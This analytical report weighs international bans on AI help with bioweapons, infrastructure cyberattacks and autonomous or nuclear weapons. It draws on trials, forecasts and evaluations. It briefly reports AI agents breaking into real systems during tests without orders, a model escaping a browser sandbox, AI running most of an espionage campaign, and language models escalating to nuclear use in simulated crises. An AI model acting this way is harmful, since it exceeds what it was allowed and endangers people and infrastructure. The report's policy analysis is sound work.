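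Helping experts a little can also matter as much as helping novices a lot. In the table, doubling the experts' success rate raises deaths slightly more than adding 9,000 unskilled newcomers who are no more willing than the experts to attack. The death totals all scale with the last of the four terms, which is the least certain.

### What the trials found

Researchers can measure one part of this, whether AI helps people complete laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. It involved 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that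 normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which used harmless material and were modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

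The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that they chose only after seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

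This result is weak evidence that AI gives a small benefit, and even weaker evidence that it gives none. The team designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. However, a separate group of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted rates of 12% and 27%. Both predictions were too high, and AI did not more than double the success rate in this trial, as they had expected it to.

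Five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet and no AI, which may interest people worried about biological terrorism as much as the result with AI. However, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory on simplified tasks, and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would face all of those difficulties and would also have to stay hidden.

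*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports very different results. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the answers worse.

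The two results are compatible because AI is very good at answering questions about biology, but answering questions is only part of laboratory work. In the Hong trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and beginners could not spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The participants with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

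Neither study measured how much AI helps a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, so they might gain more than novices did. The researchers also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models are better, and people are getting more used to working with them. There appears to be no public laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models.

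### What experts and developers expect

No trial can measure the probability of an actual attack, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. In the best-known attempt, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

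Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and its partners tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached it by April 2025.

With 100,000 deaths as the minimum, a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500. The true averages could be far higher, since a large epidemic would kill many more. But the experts who made these estimates underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test, and a similar group overestimated how much AI would help beginners with lab work. If passing the test helps an attacker less than the experts assumed, a fivefold increase is too high.

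The same experts' median estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen every order and customer, and developers kept their models proprietary and well protected. By these estimates, such safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. That is an argument for mandatory rules, and for international ones if buyers can order from another country, but a poor argument for banning the models.

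Developers' assessments of their own models are more worrying than the novice trial would suggest. The organisers of the Global Call note that companies' 2025 ratings of their newest models' potential for biological misuse ranged from medium (Anthropic) to high (OpenAI). Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones that could do far more harm. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

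Anthropic's admission runs against its commercial interest, which makes it more credible, though the company also benefits from a reputation for candour and for powerful models. The admission concerns capable groups, which the two published studies leave out. It also shows how much the effect of a ban depends on its wording. Anthropic responds to CB-1 with safeguards and sells the model. If a red line prohibited deploying any system that facilitates the development of these weapons, someone would have to decide whether the safeguards count. If regulators assessed the model without them, some products already on sale would be illegal.

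### Building on the two weapons conventions

According to The Future Society, several participants in the Athens session wanted to base red lines in this area on the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than on a new treaty, which they feared might be weaker. They would bring strategic lawsuits and ask international courts to confirm that the existing prohibitions apply to what AI systems do.

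The biological and chemical weapons conventions suit this plan because they define weapons by purpose. The biological convention covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification. The chemical convention covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and held in amounts that fit that purpose. A new poison designed by AI is therefore already illegal as a weapon, even if no list includes it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a worse model because it accepts that five states possess nuclear weapons.

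Purpose-based definitions cover the attacker much more easily than the developer. A company that releases a general model for ordinary customers has a peaceful purpose, even if it knows that a few of them may misuse it. The best legal argument relies on the duties of governments. Both conventions require states to prevent people under their jurisdiction from making these weapons, and a state that let a company release a model full of working instructions might be failing in that duty. A court would have to decide how much foreseeable help is too much, as would the drafters of a new treaty. The International Court of Justice can also rule on a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

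The Global Call's organisers give the example of prohibiting AI systems that "violate" the conventions, but only states are parties to them, so drafters would first have to turn duties of states into requirements for software. The Future Society describes guardrails, discussed in the Athens session, against generating any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that someone could use to make a CBRN agent. Read literally, this wording would rule out a good deal of work in medicine and agriculture, because many of the same molecules have peaceful uses.

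The OPCW experts make 16 recommendations but do not ask states to prohibit any AI capability. They want the organisation to keep monitoring the technology, hire people who understand it, and maintain a list of companies that offer AI for planning chemical syntheses, with particular attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. They also recommend listing signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries or an interest in highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. National authorities could use the list to recognise both deliberate misuse and honest mistakes.

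The Global Call's organisers write that the OPCW "has begun developing a list of possible misuse risks" that could become the basis for red lines. This somewhat overstates the recommendation, in which the experts name four possible indicators and suggest workshops to develop the rest. Indicators help inspectors decide where to look, but they can't simply be turned into prohibitions, because most people who trigger one will have an innocent explanation.

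Another recommendation shows a problem with a broad capability ban. The OPCW experts want the organisation to explore AI tools that could identify new routes to chemical warfare agents, especially routes that use uncontrolled ingredients. Inspectors concentrate on listed chemicals, and thousands of related compounds may be similarly deadly without falling under the current controls. To get ahead of attackers, inspectors need a system with the same capabilities an attacker would want. A ban on all such systems would deny inspectors that tool, while an exception for defensive work would again make legality depend on purpose, which is hard to check from outside.

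The biological convention covers the danger with the highest potential death toll, but it is the weaker institution and has no inspectorate that could start this work. In February 2024 the IAP, a network of the world's science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste to test how a scientific advisory body for the convention might operate, using AI as the topic. The experts called for a continuous review of AI.

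According to The Future Society, competition between powers such as the United States and China also complicates attempts to extend existing agreements, and the strategic value of offensive weapons discourages restraint.

### Whether the evidence is good enough

Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown that AI helps a novice make a biological weapon. The only large laboratory trial found no benefit on the outcome its designers chose in advance, and the impressive results come from tests done on a computer. On this view, campaigners are asking states to ban something useful because of a danger that researchers looked for and did not find.

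The trial was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. In the worked example, making success 1.4 times as likely adds 4,000 expected deaths a year, and making it 2.6 times as likely, the upper end of the interval, adds 16,000. Evidence also arrives late, so a government that requires laboratory proof before it regulates will be behind the latest models. The trial's laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, when the models tested were no longer the best available.

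Uncertainty doesn't settle the matter, though. If a trial with no significant effect cannot count against a ban, campaigners should say what result would. A fair test would include trained biologists, use current models, and last long enough for more people to finish. Until someone runs one, the developers' own findings about capable groups justify concern better than the claim that AI will turn any amateur into a bioterrorist.

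The other objection is that states cannot enforce a limit that nobody has defined. Jackson and colleagues note that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but gives no number, and Hong and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as meaningful for novices. The worked example shows why a single number would be hard to choose. Suppose states refuse to accept more than 5,000 additional expected deaths a year. AI could then raise the chance of a successful attack by at most 50% if 10,000 deaths a year were expected without it, but to as much as 51 times its original level if only 100 were expected. Nobody knows how many deaths to expect without AI, so states cannot tell how large an increase the rule would allow.

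Testing would be difficult even with an agreed number. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase in that rate, compared with about 76 in the Hong trial. Jackson and colleagues add that clean comparisons will get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because it will no longer be clear what people can do without it.

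Supporters of a ban can reply that regulators often rely on imperfect proxies. The OPCW experts discuss "red-flag" tests, in which a developer checks before release whether a model gives substantial help with the most dangerous tasks. States could agree on a confidential set of such tasks and prohibit the release of any model that completes them. This prohibition would be enforceable, but it would still have the specification problem that Field and colleagues' interviewees described.

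A ban is best justified where safeguards cannot work. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, investigate suspicious users and tighten its rules after a mistake. Once it publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove the protections, and no government can recall the copies. One country's permissive law would then expose all the others. A treaty could forbid the open release of models that fail agreed tests while allowing supervised access for medicine, industry and weapons inspectors. Such a ban would need much less evidence to justify than a ban on developing these models at all.

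## Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Like a disease, a malicious program can spread on its own once released, and it can reach other continents within hours. But while states have outlawed biological weapons, many of them employ hackers. The worst cyberattacks on record have also cost billions of dollars without killing millions of people. Campaigners for a binding ban on AI's offensive cyber abilities therefore have to explain how the losses could become catastrophic, and what states that hack each other would agree to give up.

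### How a rare attack could become a common one

Someone attacking a power company or a bank has to find a flaw in its software, develop a way to exploit it, and get from the first computer to the ones that matter. This takes skilled labour, which AI could make cheap. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that the most powerful exploits cost between $100,000 and $10 million to develop. These "elite exploits" work against very widely used software, give the attacker control of the machine, and don't depend on a mistake by the victim. A professional hacker working alone can spend at most about $10,000 on an attack, so mostly states have elite exploits.

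In April 2017 an anonymous group published several hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that were probably the most expensive cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. They found no major worm in which individual hackers used the leaked tools, although such hackers had regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005. One possible reason is that the tools were useful for only about three months, until most users had installed the security patch. AI would help attackers act within that time.

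Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small water company takes $50,000 of expert time and brings in a $20,000 ransom. Criminals would have no reason to attack at a loss. If AI cuts the cost to $500, attacking that company and a thousand others like it becomes profitable. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise would add $100 billion, enough to cross commonly cited thresholds for catastrophic damage. But a loss spread over millions of victims is the kind of harm that police, insurers and better security already deal with, and it is a poor reason for an international ban.

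For one attack to be catastrophic, many organisations must depend on the same software, the failure of one service must bring down others, and repairs must take so long that people run out of what they need. Examples of shared dependence are easy to find. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows machines and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries, according to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Failures can also cascade because telecommunications, finance, health care and transport all need electricity, as CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* explains. However, the United States has three separate grids, which makes a nationwide blackout harder to cause.

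Keeping the power off is much harder than cutting it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The study finds that attackers would need the organisation to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and that no single technical skill is the obstacle. The most capable states may already have this organisation, but fear retaliation.

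GovAI concludes that an AI system able to give amateurs this capacity would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. That is plausible, though AI agents may soon be good at running many operations at once. GovAI also considers a $10 billion attack on the grid much easier.

### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that this second simulation represents an industrial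 control system, the kind of system used in power stations. In both tests the model started with access to a small network that nobody was defending.

AISI also measures the length of tasks, in hours of expert work, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means roughly sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had published no newer estimate by late November.

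The current tests are too easy to show how fast the models are improving. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much computation a model may use, so its figures understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. But its simulated networks have no active defenders, which makes the figures overstate what an attacker could do against a defended network.

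OpenAI went further in its assessment of its own model. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra the first model at that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

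- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The security company Irregular, which tested the model together with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

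This does not fit easily with OpenAI's definition, since both of its conditions refer to hardened systems. The two companies tested different configurations, so both findings may be correct. But a treaty that banned models for defeating "hardened" systems would lead to disputes over what that word means. OpenAI responded to the designation by adding safeguards, restricting the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers, and releasing the model, whereas a red line would have required it to stop.

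### What attackers have done

NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread far beyond it. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at around $10 billion. They rely mainly on a study that counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. The study left out Ukrainian companies, although about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Another method puts the damage at only $2.6 billion. WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage, and might have done much more if an accidental off switch in its code had not ended the attack after seven hours.

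The table compares these losses with those from a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the example used for engineered diseases. It values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use.

| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $1 billion | Halstead and Righetti |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Halstead and Righetti |
| Worst plausible version of either worm | $100 billion | Halstead and Righetti |
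| Week-long blackout for 100 million Americans | $100 billion | GovAI |
| Pandemic with 10 million deaths | $100 trillion | Arithmetic |

The pandemic is 10,000 times as costly as NotPetya, and still 1,000 times as costly if each life is valued at only $1 million. The figures for the worms leave out deaths, and NotPetya did encrypt nearly every Windows computer in a group of Ukrainian hospitals, but thousands of people would have had to die to change the comparison much. In a more pessimistic scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, summarised in Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, 93 million Americans lose power, deaths rise, and losses range from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The upper figure is about 1% of annual world output, far below Bostrom's threshold for a devastated civilisation.

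The attacks of 2026 support the claim that AI makes intrusions easier and more frequent. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two of those four hit operators of critical infrastructure but caused no major disruption. Italian officials watched agents break into a large number of systems within hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing login checks. Nobody has yet shown that such an attack caused cascading failures.

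Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign shows how much of an operation AI can run, but spies, unlike saboteurs, usually want the victim's systems to keep working.

People can easily mistake outages for AI attacks. Many people suspected hackers when a series of outages affected Microsoft, American banks and air traffic in mid-November 2026. US officials found no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious, according to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026).

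### Why the line is hard to draw

The IDAIS scientists' Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks forbids AI systems from having the ability, whether or not anyone uses it, and Astra arguably has it already. The Global Call's organisers give a narrower example, a ban on the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", according to Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*. An interview about the campaign, CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, omits the word "uncontrolled". Without it, the rule could stop OpenAI from offering such a system even to vetted defenders.

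A broad capability ban would also take away a tool for repairing software, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's owner. Developers can't easily leave out the ability to find flaws. AISI thinks cyber abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A strict limit on these abilities would therefore also restrict general-purpose coding models.

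A good red line should be clear, prohibit something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere, according to an essay published by the World Economic Forum (2025). A ban on offensive hacking would struggle to meet the last two criteria because governments value it. A treaty could exempt armies and spy agencies, but it would then leave out the actors who have done the most damage, since Russia and North Korea launched the two worst attacks on record. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects governments to resist binding prohibitions in this area and favours a treaty with duties to protect critical infrastructure. These duties would help against both human and AI attackers, and states could accept them without giving up their own hackers.

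A ban on using AI for cyberattacks would also be very hard to enforce, because it can be unclear who or what was responsible for an attack. Nobody knows who carried out the Swiss attacks. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants had to advise the US president on a massive cyberattack before anyone could say who was responsible. Even when investigators identify the attacker, they may not know which model helped. The model may also have acted without orders, as AI agents did when they broke into real systems during tests in 2026.

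### Banning uncontrolled release, or arming defenders

A ban on uncontrolled release avoids part of this problem because publishing a model for anyone to download is a public act. As with biological misuse, the case for the ban depends more on the fact that nobody can undo a release than on the size of the damage. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, but users could remove such safeguards from a downloaded copy.

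There is little time to decide on a ban because downloadable models are only months behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not show whether downloadable models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two downloadable models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, come from Chinese companies, so an American or European ban would achieve little by itself.

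Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if a freely downloadable AI model allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without such a model. The median forecaster's estimate tripled, to 15%. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, and Halstead and Righetti consider some of the group's damage estimates implausibly high. In their own risk model, the first major worm would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. That would justify considerable precautions, but it is at most 2% of GovAI's figure for all cybercrime.

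Opponents of a ban reply that it would take AI away from defenders too. *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that AI found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, in October 2026, and one in Java within a month. Attackers might otherwise have found them first. Cato attributes some of November's outages to the rush to install fixes for flaws AI had discovered.

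These examples support giving defenders access, but they don't show that everyone should have it. AI helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it does much less to get the patches installed. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 31 minutes after a patch became available. Open release therefore probably favours attackers in the short run. Defenders should do better after six to twelve months, as companies use AI to remove flaws before they sell new software.

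This suggests a temporary ban, in which vetted defenders use each dangerous model before anyone may publish it. Halstead and Righetti's survey included a version that gave defenders a four-month head start. The median respondent thought that both this policy and permanently closed models with safeguards would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough. Four months would almost certainly be too short for waterworks and power stations that run equipment for decades.

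## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

States that are buying autonomous weapons are reluctant to ban them, but their diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014, nine years before the first of the AI appeals. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. It compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of the target, such as a heat shape or a radar signature. The person who launches it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). This definition excludes many military drones, because a pilot decides when they fire, and includes some weapons that contain no AI.

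### Two arguments for a ban

The humanitarian argument against autonomous weapons, which applies even if a weapon kills only one person, starts from the laws of war. These require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Campaigners doubt that a machine can make these judgements, and if it kills the wrong person, it may be unclear who is to blame. Many also object on grounds of human dignity, because a machine that kills a person reacts only to a pattern in its data. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) call such weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025).

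Military uses of AI count as a catastrophic risk only if they could kill a great many people. Cheap autonomous weapons could make mass killing easy, or automation could speed up a crisis between nuclear powers until leaders can no longer correct a mistake.

Campaigners often conflate serious harms with threats to humanity's survival. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, but also calls the technology "potentially catastrophic" and refers to "existential dangers". The specific harms it lists are grave, but none would come close to ending humanity.

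The arguments also support different rules. The dignity argument would still apply to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier, whereas someone worried only about catastrophe might welcome such a machine. A rule requiring human approval would not prevent a massacre if an officer approved the release of 10,000 armed drones over a city.

### Whether drones could kill millions

The number of available pilots limits the size of an attack with remotely piloted drones, and a pilot might refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons remove both obstacles. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit these weapons.

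Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and one in ten kills somebody. Each death then costs $10,000, so a group with $1 million could kill 100 people, as many as in a major terrorist attack. Killing 10 million people, the figure used earlier for an engineered pandemic, would take 100 million drones and $100 billion. These numbers are invented and ignore any defence, but they illustrate that the cost rises in proportion to the number of deaths, as with chemical weapons but not with a contagious disease.

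A nuclear war might reach Bostrom's 15% threshold, but cheap drones are unlikely to. Only a rich state could pay for killing on that scale with drones, and rich states already have other ways to do it. Cheap drones are still a good reason to worry about terrorism and massacres, and perhaps to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

### From faster warning to automated response

The feared path to nuclear war has five steps:

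1. Armed forces use AI to sift satellite and radar data, so they learn of a possible attack sooner.
2. Their rivals do the same and also speed up their own attacks, so each side expects to have less time to react.
3. Leaders who fear losing their weapons in a first strike let machines interpret the warnings and draft the responses, because people are too slow.
4. A government authorises some responses in advance, to follow automatically if its systems detect an attack.
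5. The other side's systems interpret the response as an attack and react to it, before anyone discovers that the first warning was false.

James Johnson, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), argues that shorter decision times and machine reasoning that people can't follow could undermine the careful signals that deterrence depends on.

Taken alone, the first step gives leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to detect and assess it, and an order to retaliate takes 5 minutes to reach the forces. The leader has 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the leader has 23. The danger comes from competition. If a rival deploys a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has only 8, even with AI. A ban on AI in early warning would then take away most of the remaining time, and all of it in this invented example.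 A ban on automated responses, the fourth step, is easier to defend.

It is also the step where human doubt matters most. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. An automatic system would have held back only if someone had programmed it in advance to doubt such a small attack. Governments might still want an automatic response to make their threats more believable. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

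### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has seen AI push a real nuclear crisis along this path, so researchers simulate parts of it. Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

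At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The exception was the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more extreme one.

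Time pressure seemed to increase nuclear use greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. This fits the worry about short decision times, but the games with deadlines also had different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

The game's rules rewarded escalation, which makes the results look worse than they are. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and enough territory won the game outright. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and no humans played the same game for comparison.

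A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about what a real state should do, based on 151 scenarios. On questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

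The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the states' real policies.

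The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 moves between the two sides. If every move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would include at least one. A tendency that looks small in a single answer can therefore matter in a long crisis. The remaining gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from the hostility that builds up during a game, which single questions don't capture.

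The language of a question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The test was a board game in which launching was always the best move and only one side had nuclear weapons, so it reveals little about how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis.

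Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, but they cite an earlier US-China wargame without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. This research is good evidence that current models give unreliable advice about nuclear crises, but weak evidence about what a government that consulted one would do. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models may still influence the assessments and options that reach the person who decides.

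### What counts as human control

Most supporters of a treaty want to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch describes a widely supported proposal under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without such control, and allow others only under such control.

No treaty defines the term. It roughly means that someone knows enough about the weapon and its target to predict what will happen, has the time and authority to refuse, and can stop the attack. This doesn't always require approving each shot. A ship's commander who switches on an air-defence gun for ten minutes, in an area with no civilian traffic, can predict what the gun will do. Approval alone is also not enough, because an officer who approves every name on a target list may know almost nothing about any of them.

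Military systems already in use further blur the line between human and machine control. Playtech's *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa* reports that some Ukrainian and Russian drones use AI for part of the identification and guidance on the final approach to the target. It also reports that Israel's army used AI in Gaza to list possible targets much faster than human analysts could. Rights groups pointed out that the dead included civilians and people whose links to militants were unclear. When a machine supplies targets faster than people can study them, the people approving them must either delay the attacks or trust the machine.

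An outsider can hardly tell whether an officer is checking a system's proposed targets carefully or just approving them. Suppose the system proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are lawful. A careful officer rejects ten and a careless one approves them all, so their records differ. If the system improves until 99 are lawful, the careful officer rejects only one, and the two records look nearly the same. An army could test its officers by adding known false targets to the list. Foreign inspectors could do this only with access to a working targeting system, which few armies would allow.

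A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons faces the same problem with less time. If AI systems have classified an attack warning as real and generated the only three options, the president still chooses among them. This would comply with a ban on letting AI decide to launch, even though most of the reasoning came from software.

### Pledges and votes on nuclear command

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement has no legal force, doesn't define control, and provides no way to check compliance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. India repeated its commitment at the UN on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For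 "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that integrate AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons, and four of those six (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) had already promised to keep humans in charge of the decision to use them. These four may have objected because the resolution covers whole systems, much of which governments may want to automate, and not only the final decision.

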